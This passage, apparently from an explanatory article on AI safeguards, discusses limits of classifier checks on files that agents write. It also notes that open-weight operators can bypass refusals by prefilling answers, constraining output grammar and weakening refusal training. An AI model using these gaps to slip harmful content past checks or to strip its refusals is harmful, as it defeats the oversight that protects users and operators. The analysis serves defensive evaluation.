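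Checking the files an agent writes could work, since Qwen3Guard flagged nearly all the answers in Wu and colleagues' single-prompt tests, where the harmful text was in the reply itself. If an agent had put the same text in a file, Qwen3Guard would have needed to read the file to find it. No one seems to have published how much more harm a file check catches. Researchers could measure this by running the same classifier on the requests, final messages and files from one set of agent runs, including harmless runs to count false alarms.

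A file check can withhold a file, but it can't recall one that the agent has already emailed or uploaded. For actions that are hard to undo, the software would have to check the content first. The check also has to extract text from spreadsheets, code and images, and a classifier trained on prose may judge that text poorly. The check will flag legitimate test data unless it takes the purpose into account.

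### Who controls the interface

These measures protect against different people. A customer using Claude through Anthropic's service can't restore prefills on a model that rejects them, but the customer writes the system prompt and can leave out an instruction like SafeRedirect. That instruction doesn't protect against a customer who wants the harmful content. It is useful to a company that wants to protect its product from its own users, who usually can't change any of these settings.

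Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the whole interface. They can write the start of the answer, impose a grammar that allows no refusal, and leave out any safety instruction or file check. They can also weaken the model's built-in refusal training, as the edited models in Struppek and colleagues' survey show.
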